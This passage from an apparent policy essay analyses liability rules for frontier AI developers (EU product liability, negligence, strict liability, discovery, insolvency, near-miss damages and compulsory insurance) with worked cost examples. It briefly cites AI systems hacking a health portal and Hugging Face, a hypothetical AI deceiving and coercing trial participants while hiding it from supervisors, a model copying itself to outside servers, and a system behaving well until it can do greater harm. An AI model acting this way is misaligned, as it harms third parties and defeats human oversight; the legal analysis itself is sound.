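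A producer can't rely on the defence just because it didn't know about a defect. Interpreting the earlier directive in 1997, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producers are judged against the most advanced knowledge available, whatever the usual practice in their industry, as long as that knowledge was accessible. If a $20m test that would reveal a defect already exists and is accessible, a developer that chose not to run it should not be able to use the defence, so it has much the same reason to test as under ordinary strict liability.

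If nobody has invented the test, however, the developer can use the defence and owes nothing, so it has no reason to spend money on inventing one. It may even have a reason not to, because a new test adds to the knowledge that courts will take into account. In the example with a 10% chance, the developer's expected cost would rise from nothing to $20m once the test existed, even if using it were free. So although the defence preserves the incentive to use known methods, it removes the incentive to find new ones, which is the kind of research that frontier AI needs most.

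The new directive limits the defence by requiring the producer to show that the defect was undiscoverable both when the product first reached the market and for as long as the product remained within the producer's control. A developer that runs a model on its own servers and keeps updating it therefore has a reason to follow new research after release.

The directive also lets member states remove the defence. Those that had already done so may keep their rules, and others may remove it for particular categories of products if this is proportionate and serves the public interest. Under the directive's 1985 predecessor, Finland and Luxembourg removed the defence for all products, Spain for food and medicines, and France for products derived from the human body. A government that wanted developers to pay for undiscoverable hazards could try to justify removing it for frontier models.

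Member states have until December 9, 2026, to put the new directive into national law. It applies to products that reach the market after that date, while the 1985 directive continues to govern earlier ones. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether the 1985 directive covers software, so a model's release date could determine whether someone it harms has a claim under either directive.

Even without the defence, the directive would leave important gaps. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not for property or data used only for professional purposes. The directive also applies only to products that have reached the market or entered service. Hugging Face therefore could not have used it to recover its own losses from OpenAI's internal tests.

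### Whether releasing a model can be negligent in itself

American courts will mostly apply negligence to frontier AI cases unless legislators or judges choose another rule. Weil expects reasonable care to cover only well-established safety practices. If so, a developer can release a dangerous model without being negligent when no such practice would have made it safe. Weil wrote in 2024 that van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung had acknowledged that only strict liability rewards a developer for seeking new ways to reduce risk.

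Ramakrishnan's 2026 defence of negligence relies on a broader view of reasonable care. He argues that negligence can cover risky internal use, failing to protect a model from theft, and carelessly entrusting others with a highly dangerous model, even one with no defect. On this view, developers always know of at least one precaution, which is not to release the model. If the danger is great enough, releasing it can be negligent even though nobody knows how to make it safe.

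The difference becomes clearer if we remove the safeguard from the example. The model still has a 25% chance of carrying a 3% probability of harm, so its expected harm is $82.5m, and the developer can prevent that harm only by not releasing it. Suppose a release is worth $60m, all of it to the developer, so that on average it does more harm than good. A court that asks only about established safety practices would excuse the release, as Weil fears, while a court that follows Ramakrishnan could find it negligent.

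In this case Ramakrishnan's approach also makes the developer investigate. Releasing the model untested would bring in $60m but expose the developer to $82.5m of expected damages. If the developer runs the $20m test and releases the model only if the risk turns out to be 0.1%, its expected gain is $25m. Strict liability also makes testing worthwhile, with an expected gain of $17.5m.

But suppose the release is worth $100m. A court that considers only the average harm will now find an untested release reasonable, because $100m is more than $82.5m. The developer can keep the whole $100m if it doesn't test, but expects only $55m if it does, so it doesn't test, even though testing would make society $30m better off. Strict liability would make it test, because its expected gain would be $47.5m with the test and $17.5m without it.

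Weil's criticism therefore still applies, but more narrowly. Negligence liability can discourage a release that looks dangerous on the known facts, but it gives the developer no reason to learn more when the release looks worthwhile on those facts. Ramakrishnan's approach can meet this criticism if courts also treat failure to investigate as negligent. They would then have the difficult task of deciding which investigations a developer should have made.

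In the same example, strict liability has a weakness if people other than the developer receive most of the benefit. Suppose the release is worth $100m to society but the developer collects less than about $37m of it. A strictly liable developer would then neither test nor release the model, although testing it and releasing it only if the risk proved to be 0.1% would produce an expected benefit of $47.5m. This is a version of Ramakrishnan's objection that strict liability can suppress useful services. It also applies to safety research, because a developer that has abandoned a model has no reason to study it.

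Negligence also leaves victims with the problem of proving that the developer was at fault. Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction" doctrine, under which a victim could take a case to a jury by showing that the model had behaved in a clearly flawed way, without further evidence of what the developer had done wrong. A stricter version would require the developer to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

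He suggests that behavior could count as a malfunction if it would be a crime or an intentional wrong had a person done it, if it violates clear public expectations of safety, or if it conflicts with the developer's own intentions for the model. An agent that hacks into a government health portal while looking up medical spending would probably qualify on any of these grounds. The developer could then no longer win the case early simply because the victim had no evidence about how the agent was trained or tested.

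The doctrine could also encourage testing. Suppose the safeguard is available again, and a developer that tests and responds properly can always persuade a jury that it was careful. If there is a 25% chance that the 3% figure applies, testing and complying costs the developer $32.5m. It will do this rather than nothing only if it expects juries to hold untested developers liable at least 39% of the time. A right to reach the jury may therefore be enough to encourage testing if juries are suspicious of developers that did not test, but not if they readily accept ignorance as an excuse.

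Courts have begun to consider such claims. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the claims against Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI. Ramakrishnan treats the decision as initial evidence that victims of seriously flawed behavior can find enough proof of negligence to reach a jury. The parties later settled, so the case offers little evidence of what a jury would have required. Ramakrishnan also cites a California statute that prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted on its own, though the victim may still have to prove that the developer was careless.

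Negligence law has another gap that would weaken the incentive to test for cyberattacks. Ramakrishnan points out that developers generally have no duty to avoid causing purely financial or emotional harm, except in narrow circumstances. If a carelessly developed sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim. If a developer expected most of the $10bn in the safeguard example to be purely financial loss, it would have little reason to run the test, however strictly courts defined reasonable care.

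Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty of care to the release of agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person took them. This would cover an agent that steals or commits fraud on its own initiative. The duty's reach is less clear when a model does what its user asked, such as giving accurate laboratory advice to someone who hides a plan to make a weapon. The victim would then probably have to show that the developer should have investigated that use before release.

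## What lawsuits reveal after harm, and what they lead firms to hide

When a victim has to show that a developer should have investigated a danger, most of the evidence is in the developer's own files. A lawsuit can force the developer to hand those files over, but a developer that expects to be sued may also decide not to create them.

### From an injury to the public record

A lawsuit can begin only if the injured person knows whom to sue. It starts with a complaint, which makes the accusations public before anyone has tested them. In the next stage, discovery, each side can demand documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath. Both sides may hire experts to explain the evidence. Most cases settle before a verdict.

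Jacob and Shapira, in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (2022), show that even cases that settle can inform the public. After parents sued the makers of certain cribs and car seats and settled, Chicago Tribune reporters used depositions and other documents from the lawsuits in a prize-winning series on unsafe baby products. In another case, DuPont had for decades released the toxic chemical C8 while making Teflon, without telling the public or regulators. A farmer living beside its West Virginia plant sued, and his case brought out internal documents on the chemical's dangers. Federal regulators eventually stepped in.

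Discovery worked against DuPont because the company knew more than anyone else. Discovery moves knowledge from a firm to outsiders, so it achieves little when the firm is as ignorant as they are. New knowledge then has to come mainly from the experts plaintiffs hire. Ramakrishnan cites evidence from Reynolds (2017), in *The Role of Private Litigation in the Automotive Recall Process*, that private lawyers' own investigations help start car recalls. Reynolds attributes this partly to the legal test for a defective design, which leads plaintiffs to pay an engineer or other expert to examine the car closely.

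Plaintiffs may struggle to find such experts for frontier AI. Ramakrishnan points out that many people who understand the models have worked for the leading developers, and he thinks it reasonable to assume they still have shares or friends there. Independent evaluators also depend on developers for access to models, and could lose it by testifying against them. When a model runs on the developer's servers, its user has only a record of its answers to give an expert, whereas a car owner can hand over the car.

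Much of what a lawsuit uncovers never reaches the public. According to Jacob and Shapira, most settlements are confidential, because defendants will pay extra for secrecy and plaintiffs have little reason to refuse. Courts may also issue protective orders that keep discovery documents confidential, and many contracts send disputes to private arbitration. They consider arbitration the worst of the three for public knowledge, since reporters often start by counting the complaints filed against a company in court. The Center for Justice & Democracy's *Fact Sheet*, an advocacy group's summary of Reynolds's findings, also lists confidential settlements and protective orders among the obstacles to learning about dangerous cars.

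Regulators can miss the warnings too. Jacob and Shapira note that people had known of faulty ignition switches in General Motors cars for years before lawsuits by victims' families made the problem clear enough for regulators to act. *Early Warning Reporting* (2002) describes an earlier attempt to alert regulators sooner. After the recall of Firestone tires fitted to Ford vehicles, new federal rules required vehicle makers to report information about lawsuits to the road-safety agency. The agency gave no sign of asking the same of the lawyers who brought the lawsuits.

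Jacob and Shapira suggest releasing information automatically. If, say, five families complained of the same defect, the fifth complaint would make basic details of the first four public, even if those cases had settled in secret. This would help with a chatbot that harms many users in similar ways, but it would do little about a rare catastrophe, where the first complaint may come after most of the damage.

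### Why negligence suits may reveal more

Jacob and Shapira argue that the liability rule determines what the parties have to investigate. Under strict liability, the plaintiff needs to prove only the harm and its cause. Under negligence, the plaintiff also has to ask what the defendant knew and when, whether it could have prevented the harm, and how its conduct compared with similar firms'. This makes it harder for defendants to withhold internal documents as irrelevant. In the safeguard example, a strictly liable developer could pay for the $10bn harm without anybody learning whether it had run the $20m test, while a negligence trial might depend on that question.

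Doctors' lobbying offers some evidence that defendants fear the publicity of a lawsuit. In the 1990s, doctors' organizations in several countries asked to replace negligence with strict liability for medical accidents, although this would have made it easier for patients to win. Jacob and Shapira argue that the doctors feared a public examination of their conduct more than the damages, because insurance covers damages but not a lost reputation. They also cite an Israeli study in which defendants paid more in medical settlements than courts awarded for the same kinds of accident. They describe the evidence for the benefits of this kind of publicity as suggestive, and recommend weighing those benefits only as one consideration among several.

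Strict liability and negligence differ less in practice than in theory. Even under strict liability, a plaintiff who wants punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant, has to look into the defendant's state of mind. Claims over a product's design usually involve weighing its risks against its benefits, which resembles a negligence inquiry.

Many scholars would apply strict liability to new and dangerous technologies. Jacob and Shapira favor negligence for some of them, because outsiders already expect accidents and mainly need to know whether a particular one was avoidable. Their main example is a fatal 2016 crash involving a Tesla on autopilot. Early reports blamed the car, but seven months later the federal road-safety agency found no defect in its collision-avoidance system and attributed the crash to the driver. Press coverage then became much more favorable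 to Tesla.

That example shows the value of a thorough investigation, but a regulator carried out the investigation. Jacob and Shapira reply that agencies have limited resources and cannot investigate every crash. *Tort Law as a Public Good* (Hemel 2016) gives other reasons to value lawsuits as a source of information. They pit two parties with similar stakes against each other, and they are further removed from interest-group politics. But the fullest accounts of the Hugging Face attack came from OpenAI and the three researchers it admitted, without discovery.

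A bigger difficulty for frontier AI is that reputation protects strangers poorly. Patients can avoid a careless surgeon, but people who might be infected by an engineered disease can't protect themselves by choosing a different AI developer. Jacob and Shapira accept this limit, citing studies which show that investors punish firms severely for deceiving customers or investors, but only mildly for harming third parties, for example through pollution. Information from a lawsuit over harm to strangers is therefore more likely to have an effect by prompting a regulator to act, as it did with C8. This makes the informational case for negligence stronger where an agency has the power to act on what the courts uncover.

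### The lawsuits over chatbots

Lawsuits against OpenAI and Character Technologies offer an early test of these arguments. In August 2025 the estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot had encouraged him. The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI moved the launch of its GPT-4o model up to May 13, 2024, to beat Google's Gemini by a day, and squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. They also claim that its chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled safety staff who wanted more time to look for weaknesses.

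Ramakrishnan cites six further complaints against OpenAI from November and December 2025 that make similar allegations. One also alleges that Microsoft approved the release knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short. These are accusations, not court findings. In its answer in the Raine case, OpenAI says that it tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, that the model passed, and that the company kept updating it after release. It also says that Raine had an existing mental illness.

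The plaintiffs' lawyers in Raine wrote the complaint before any discovery in the case, so they had to assemble its account of the launch from other sources. Ramakrishnan takes the detail in that account as evidence that victims will investigate a developer's conduct even if courts no longer require it, because a jury that considers the conduct outrageous may award much more. He uses this to answer the objection that the public would learn less under his malfunction doctrine, which would let a jury infer carelessness from clearly flawed behavior. He also thinks it wrong to make a person with a strong claim pay for an investigation mainly so that others can learn from it.

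A settlement can end an inquiry before a jury decides whether a company was careless, as happened in the Florida case against Character Technologies. A victim's family may reasonably prefer a settlement to years of litigation, even though other parents would learn more from a trial.

Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer argued that a model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers instead claimed to have taken reasonable precautions. Shared ignorance therefore matters little in these disputes, because they concern a hazard that OpenAI says it tested for. The disputes also complicate the claim that lawsuits discourage testing, since OpenAI's defense relies on the tests it ran and the results it published, and a company with no tests to cite would have a weaker defense.

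### Why a developer may prefer not to know

Ramakrishnan thinks the threat of lawsuits will nevertheless discourage developers from investigating. A test record can help a victim prove that a model was capable of causing the injury. It can also prove that the developer knew of the danger, which may lead to punitive damages. Bad publicity gives any company some reason to avoid discovering dangers, but makers of cars and chemicals answer to regulators who can demand tests and reports. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable pressure on AI developers, so he expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage them more.

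The law firm Morgan Lewis warns carmakers in *Automotive Manufacturers Rising Litigation Risks Fuel Caution* (2025) that plaintiffs increasingly base their claims on manufacturers' own recall documents, and that even a voluntary recall can lead to a lawsuit. It recommends that legal, compliance and technical teams coordinate what they write. This advice is evidence that lawsuits affect how companies describe a danger, but it does not establish that carmakers look for fewer dangers.

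*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that thorough safety records reduce a developer's exposure to liability. It relies partly on research into nuclear security, in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good records of how a company manages risk can help it in court and make insurance easier to obtain. But the paper also describes how Japan's nuclear industry overlooked uncomfortable knowledge before the 2011 Fukushima disaster while complying with formal procedures.

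Both effects are plausible, and which one is stronger probably depends on whether the company can fix the dangers it finds. A record that the company found and removed a danger helps it in court, but if it could not remove the danger and released the model on schedule anyway, the record may be the plaintiff's best evidence. When nobody knows how to make a model safe, developers will more often find dangers they cannot remove.

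### Why strict liability does not solve the problem

Ignorance is no defense under strict liability, but victims still have to prove that the firm's model caused the harm, and the firm may hold the evidence. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer must choose between running a model on its own servers, where it can log what people do with it, and publishing the weights. If a criminal uses the published model for a cyberattack, the victims may be unable to show which model he used. The need to prove causation thus gives the developer a reason to choose the more dangerous kind of release. Negligence, unlike strict liability, also gives it a reason for restraint, because a jury might find it careless to publish the weights.

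Suppose that in the safeguard example the developer is strictly liable and there is a 25% chance that the 3% figure is correct. If the developer runs the $20m test, its records will let victims prove causation every time, whereas without the test they will succeed only some of the time.

| Chance that victims can prove causation without test records | Developer's expected cost if it does nothing | Expected cost if it tests and installs the safeguard when needed | Cheaper choice |
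|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | $61.9m | $55m | Test |
| 50% | $41.3m | $55m | Do nothing |
| 10% | $8.3m | $55m | Do nothing |

Strict liability gives a developer reason to investigate only when victims can prove their case without the results. The developer will test only if victims could prove causation at least two-thirds of the time without its records. If they could do so less than about 42% of the time, it would refuse even a free test.

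Punitive damages can also discourage testing. Suppose victims can always prove causation, but a jury that sees a recorded risk of 3% adds punitive damages even when the developer installed the safeguard. If those damages exceeded about 77% of the compensation, the developer would do better to install the safeguard without testing and keep no record of the probability. Ramakrishnan notes that a legislature could abolish punitive damages, but he thinks the drawbacks would be too great, because compensation alone may be too small to make firms careful.

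Negligence law has a similar problem. Weil points out that a victim must show both that the developer should have done more testing and that the testing would have prevented the injury. If the developer never ran the test, nobody knows what it would have found. A rule that excuses developers for hazards they didn't know about is even worse, because of the incentives it creates before release.

### Ways to make investigation safer for the developer, or ignorance more expensive

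Courts could make causation easier to prove. Calabresi, by then a federal judge, ruled in *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998) that a jury may infer causation when an act was negligent because it raised the risk of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happened. Ramakrishnan cites this as one of several ways courts help plaintiffs who have strong evidence of carelessness. If a jury could draw the same inference when a developer failed to run a test, the developer would gain less from skipping it.

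Protected reporting instead limits how plaintiffs can use what a developer finds. A legislature could let developers report test results to an agency and keep those reports out of evidence in court. This would encourage candor but remove the documents that make negligence suits informative. A narrower protection would stop juries from awarding punitive damages merely because a developer knew of a risk, but still allow them if the developer ignored what its tests found. In the example above, the developer would then have the right incentive to test, and victims could still use the records to claim compensation.

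Ramakrishnan proposes that legislatures consider extra damages when a developer harms someone and has failed to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident. They might impose similar penalties on a developer that had not hired competent, independent investigators, and make its directors personally liable after a catastrophe. He also suggests penalties for omitting a safety measure that a comparable developer already used, if the omission plausibly led to a catastrophe. Courts would then not have to decide what was technically possible, but this last rule would apply only after a comparable developer had used the measure.

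These penalties share a weakness. They take effect only after a victim wins, so they have to be largest where ignorance best protects the developer. In the safeguard example, if victims could prove causation half the time without the test records, damages a third larger than the harm would be enough to make the developer test. If they could prove it only 10% of the time, damages would have to be almost seven times the harm, or about $67bn.

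A duty to test that an agency can enforce before any injury avoids this difficulty. With the same 10% chance of proof, a fine of about $47m for skipping the test would be enough if the agency always noticed. The agency would only have to check whether the developer had run an adequate test, not trace any harm to the model. Although Ramakrishnan defends negligence rules, he also doubts that any change to liability rules can fully overcome a developer's reasons for avoiding bad news. He wants the law to require developers to investigate, and to let officials or independent firms check their work before harm occurs.

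## Harms too large to pay for, and risks insurers cannot price

Damages of $67bn can fully influence a developer only if it has about $67bn to lose. In Shavell's accident model, a strictly liable firm that could pay in full minimizes x + p(x)h, where x is its spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident, and h is the harm an accident would cause. The judgment-proof problem arises when the firm's assets, y, are smaller than h. A court can then take only y, so the firm minimizes x + p(x)y and takes only as much care as it would if the harm were y.

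### What a developer worth $1bn would do

Suppose the developer in the safeguard example has assets of $1bn, a tenth of the possible harm. If the true probability is 3%, the $50m safeguard is worth $240m to society but saves the developer only $24m. If the true probability is 0.1%, it saves the developer only $0.8m, so the developer leaves it out in both cases.

This developer would have no reason to run the $20m test even if it were free, because neither result would lead it to install the safeguard. Insolvency thus removes the reason to learn about a hazard as well as the reason to guard against it.

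A richer developer behaves differently. The table assumes strict liability, victims who always sue and win, and a 25% chance that the 3% figure is correct.

| Developer's assets | Installs the safeguard if it knows the probability is 3% | Pays $20m for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Below about $2.1bn | No | No |
| About $2.1bn to $5.4bn | Yes | No |
| Above about $5.4bn | Yes | Yes |

A developer worth $3bn would pay only $5.5m to learn the test result. If an agency ran the test and published the result, this developer would act on it, but the one worth $1bn would carry on as before.

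Limited assets also make precautions slightly cheaper, because victims cannot take money that a firm has already spent. But this discount applies only if an accident happens. For the developer worth $1bn, it reduces the cost of the $50m safeguard by about $0.3m when the true probability is 3%.

The number of real developers in this position depends on the size of the harm. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, used $20bn as a benchmark because he thought it was about the most liability cover any company could buy. Trout works for an AI insurer, which did not fund the paper. He found it extremely unlikely that a $20bn judgment would exhaust the assets of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft, but thought it could bankrupt many start-ups. He was unsure about OpenAI, then valued at $300bn, because it might be able to raise the money from investors. In September 2026 Reuters,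 citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4tn. But investors could withdraw much of that value after a catastrophe, when victims would need it.

Trout concluded that large developers take too little care more because of overconfidence and the race for market share than because of insolvency. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't act much differently if their companies had to keep $20bn in cash for accidents. That is an intuition about two people, and Trout also reports strong evidence from environmental accidents that firms with few assets take less care. His $20bn benchmark also leaves out the largest harms, which could bankrupt any developer.

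### Whether negligence works better near insolvency

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives better incentives than strict liability when a developer could not pay for the harm. Suppose a developer with assets of less than $1tn can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1% risk of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1tn after the cautious release and $5tn after the more profitable one. A strictly liable developer loses everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, a jury might find the developer not liable if it had chosen the cautious release, which gives it a reason to do so.

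The chance of being excused can be worth a lot of money. If the developer has $500bn and expects juries to excuse only the cautious release, choosing that release removes a 1% chance of losing everything. The developer would give up as much as $5bn of profit for this, but nothing under strict liability.

The argument stops working in Ramakrishnan's second example, in which a developer worth $5bn can choose among three safety regimes to reduce the risk of a $200bn harm.

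| Safety regime | Cost | Remaining risk | Total expected cost to society | Expected cost to a strictly liable developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 2% | $4bn | $100m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2.01bn | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1.05bn | $75m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $400m | $205m |

The comprehensive regime is best for society, but a strictly liable developer chooses the basic one. Ramakrishnan says that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the stronger regimes, depending on how closely courts' decisions follow the reductions in risk. This is right for the advanced regime, since the developer pays $50m instead of $60m if adopting it removes all liability. But even full immunity would not persuade the developer to spend $200m on the comprehensive regime, because it can adopt the basic one and risk bankruptcy for $60m. It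 would comply only if it had assets of more than $30bn.

This developer would therefore take only the basic precautions if a court demanded the best ones, but would adopt the advanced regime if the court demanded less. The judge would have to know the developer's finances as well as the hazard to choose the standard well.

In the safeguard example, a negligence rule makes little difference. When the probability is known to be 3%, the rule lowers the assets a developer must have before it installs the safeguard from about $2.1bn to $1.7bn. The developer worth $1bn still prefers an expected loss of $30m to a certain cost of $50m.

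Ramakrishnan also expects negligence to give lawyers more influence inside a company. Under that rule, a general counsel can tell executives that good testing offers some protection against ruin, an argument unavailable under strict liability. This effect could matter even where the two rules differ little in the calculations above, though it depends on executives listening to their lawyers.

### Damages for near misses

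If nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe, a court could instead charge for the risk when a smaller accident reveals it. Weil imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a dangerous drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1tn of harm on average. The expected harm is $2bn. Divided among the participants, that would give each of them $20m in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

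Existing law makes such an award difficult to obtain, because courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. They are also reluctant to approve punitive damages many times larger than the compensation, and here they are 200 times larger. Weil believes that state courts and legislatures both have the power to change these rules.

The $2bn award gives the right incentive only if the 0.2% figure means one catastrophe for every 500 near misses. If it is instead the chance that a deployment causes a catastrophe, and only one deployment in ten produces a near miss, the developer expects to pay $200m per deployment for a risk with an expected cost to society of $2bn. The award would then have to be $20bn.

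Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, accepts that punitive damages can deter the most extreme risks only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. He calculates that with 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. With only ten, they probably can't deter those risks. If the largest insurable loss is $20bn, Trout's figure, then covering a $1tn catastrophe would take at least 50 near misses per catastrophe.

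Much lower ratios of near misses to catastrophes would help in the safeguard example, because the harm is only ten times the developer's assets. Suppose the developer, worth $1bn, loses everything after either a near miss or the catastrophe, and the safeguard prevents both equally well. If there are two near misses for each catastrophe, the developer behaves as if it had $3bn to lose, which is enough to make it install the safeguard if it knows the probability is 3%. With five near misses per catastrophe, it also runs the test. With nine, it has the same incentives as a developer that could pay the full $10bn.

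But a developer may find it cheaper to prevent near misses than catastrophes. Suppose there are nine near misses for each catastrophe, the true probability is 3%, and a cheap filter prevents 95% of the near misses but none of the catastrophes. The filter cuts the developer's expected bill from $300m to $43.5m. With the filter in place, the safeguard would save the developer less than $35m, so the developer would leave it out. Weil recognizes this danger, though he sees no strong reason to expect it. He also points out that a more capable system might behave well until it had an opportunity to do far more harm, so no small accident would come first.

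Near misses may be common for some hazards and almost absent for others. The break-ins of 2026 suggest that agents can cause many small hacking incidents before a large one. But a person who tries and fails to make a virus may injure nobody, leaving no plaintiff. If near misses prove unlikely, Weil would consider official approval before release as a backstop.

### What a jury would have to estimate

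Weil calls estimating an unrealized catastrophe a formidable challenge, but expects a jury that has seen a near miss to be better placed to do it than a regulator acting beforehand. The safeguard example supports this expectation. If near misses and catastrophes always occur in the same ratio, a near miss is 30 times as likely when the true probability of harm is 3% as when it is 0.1%. A jury that gave the 3% figure a 25% chance of being correct before a near miss should give it about a 91% chance afterward.

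To set the damages, though, the jury also needs the ratio of catastrophes to near misses, which is hard to estimate from one near miss when nobody has seen a catastrophe. In the drug trial, one jury might choose 0.02% and award $200m, while another might choose 2% and award $20bn.

A developer with enough money might still have roughly the right incentive if juries erred equally in both directions. Suppose the correct award is $2bn, but half of juries award nothing and half award $4bn. A developer worth $10bn would pay $2bn on average. A developer worth $3bn couldn't pay the larger award in full, so it would pay only $1.5bn on average. Inaccurate juries therefore bring back some of the insolvency problem that near-miss damages are meant to solve.

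### Making developers buy insurance

Compulsory insurance would make developers pay for the risk of harm before they release a model. Weil proposes that legislatures require more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither buy a policy nor raise enough capital from investors to insure itself could not deploy its model. Someone would still have to decide how much cover each model needed, which Weil says would require regulators to estimate the greatest harm it was likely to do.

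Suppose the developer worth $1bn must insure the full $10bn, and the insurer charges a premium equal to the expected harm. With a 25% chance of the 3% figure, the premium is $82.5m if the developer neither tests nor installs the safeguard. If it tests, and installs the safeguard only if the result is 3%, its expected total cost is $55m, including the premium. The developer now has the same reason to test as a company that could pay for the harm itself.

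If the insurer instead charged every developer a fixed $82.5m, testing would save the developer nothing, but the premium would still discourage a release worth less than that. Trout makes a similar point in reply to critics who doubt that insurers can tell a careful AI company from a careless one. Premiums based on a company's size and the uses of its products could still limit how much risky activity it takes on, even if they did little to improve its precautions.

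Insurers may not offer cover at a price close to the expected harm. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects cover of up to a few hundred million dollars for AI catastrophes to cost about 6% to 10% of the maximum payout each year, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber insurance. Above $500m, he thinks insurers would probably refuse to sell. A price of 6% is twice the higher probability in the safeguard example. If an insurer offered $10bn of cover at that rate, it would charge $600m a year, and the developer might have to abandon a model that was worth releasing.

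High premiums are partly a sensible response to ambiguity. When several insurers quote for a hazard that none of them understands, the one that quotes lowest has probably underestimated it most. But a premium that is high because of ambiguity improves safety only if the developer can lower it by producing evidence.

### When insurers reduce risk and when they exclude it

Insurance can also make firms less careful, because someone else pays for their accidents. Trout finds that insurers are most likely to reduce harm overall, despite this effect, when they have a lot to lose from a few large customers. He cites studies of pollution in which cover for small, frequent spills sometimes led to more harm, while cover for large accidents such as oil spills appeared to reduce it. Insurance staff told him that policies worth more than about $100m receive far more attention than smaller ones.

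Specialized insurers often do well too. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers only the nuclear industry, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts each plant's premium based on its findings. A frontier AI insurer could similarly send engineers to check test environments for internet connections.

Insurers can also save money by helping customers avoid liability without making anyone safer. Trout cites cyber insurers that hired lawyers who kept damaging information hidden. He therefore prefers strict liability, which leaves less to argue about in court and makes preventing accidents the better investment. Under negligence, an insurer that covered a whole industry might discourage safety research, since a better technique could raise the standard all its customers had to meet. Compulsory insurance weakens Ramakrishnan's case for negligence near insolvency, because it gives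 victims someone who can pay and works better when the developer can't escape liability by pointing to common practice.

In 2025 brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, such as those from false information and copyright claims, but few policies mentioned AI explicitly. Trout reports that insurers were writing more AI exclusions, and that in November Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording, was about to introduce exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A few insurers had begun to offer explicit AI cover. But policies almost always capped what they would pay for a single claim and excluded losses from war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, so a company well insured against a chatbot's mistakes could still have almost no cover for a catastrophe.

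A badly designed mandate could leave that gap in place. Trout describes one that applies to many developers and business users, requires only about $100m of cover and allows exclusions. Under such a mandate, insurers would compete for the ordinary risks, exclude the catastrophic ones and wait for claims before working out what to charge. Large developers would use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company and have little reason to challenge its decisions.

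Trout prefers a mandate that applies only to a few frontier developers and to specific catastrophes, with at least $2bn of cover, no exclusions for those catastrophes and no captives. Because ordinary insurers would probably refuse to provide this cover, the developers could form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they didn't, the government could make insurance companies share the risk through a joint association. A mutual could borrow engineers from its members, but its view of the risks might also be as optimistic as theirs. He would therefore require it to earn a high rating for financial strength.

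In the safeguard example, even $2bn of cover is too little to justify the test. Added to the developer's own $1bn, it puts $3bn at stake, which is enough to make the safeguard worthwhile at 3%. But the developer would need about $4.4bn of cover before testing lowered its total expected cost.

### Turning scenarios into prices

An insurer can set a premium only for events it has considered. Trout's case studies suggest that insurers price hazards fairly well when they know what might happen but not how likely it is, as with nuclear accidents. They did badly with events they had not considered, such as the September 11 attacks and the long business closures of the Covid-19 pandemic.

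*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to identify more possible AI catastrophes before they happen. One team writes detailed stories of such catastrophes, including what would cause them and what might limit the damage. Insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each event is and how much it would cost, and decision-makers combine the estimates. The teams repeat the process to find events they had not yet imagined.

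The proposal takes its idea from American terrorism insurance. In 2024 a federal program asked insurers to suppose that a car bomb had exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta, spreading radioactive cesium about 10 kilometers downwind. Insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. The exercise is a precedent for only half of the proposal, because insurers did not have to estimate the probability of the attack, which is the harder task for frontier AI.

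Carpenter and colleagues turn scenarios into prices by starting from a standard insurance model, the compound Poisson process. Catastrophes arrive at random, and each causes a loss of random size. Total losses up to time t are X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t), where N(t) is the number of catastrophes by then and each Z is the loss from one of them. In the simple version, the expected loss per year is the average number of catastrophes per year multiplied by the average loss. If underwriters expect a $10bn cyberattack once in 200 years and a $2bn one once in 50 years, the expected losses are $50m and $40m a year, so the annual premium would be $90m before expenses and profit.

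An insurer that relied only on past AI catastrophes would put this figure at zero, and the figure also leaves out events that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues argue that writing scenarios partly corrects this underestimate. They also expect scenarios to restrain excessive pessimism, because underwriters can give little weight to a story whose steps are implausible. But a vivid story can make an unlikely event seem likely, which is a reason to keep the writers separate from the underwriters, as the proposal does.

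Scenarios can be useful even when their details turn out to be wrong. In December 2025, Trout described a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. An insurer that had taken Trout's example seriously might already have asked how OpenAI isolated its test environment.

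An underwriter with a good scenario still doesn't know how likely the harm is. In the safeguard example, everyone has already imagined the $10bn harm, but the premium should be either $10m or $300m depending on which probability is correct. Writing scenarios can turn unawareness into Knightian uncertainty, but someone then has to run the test to learn which probability to use.

### Whether to copy the nuclear scheme

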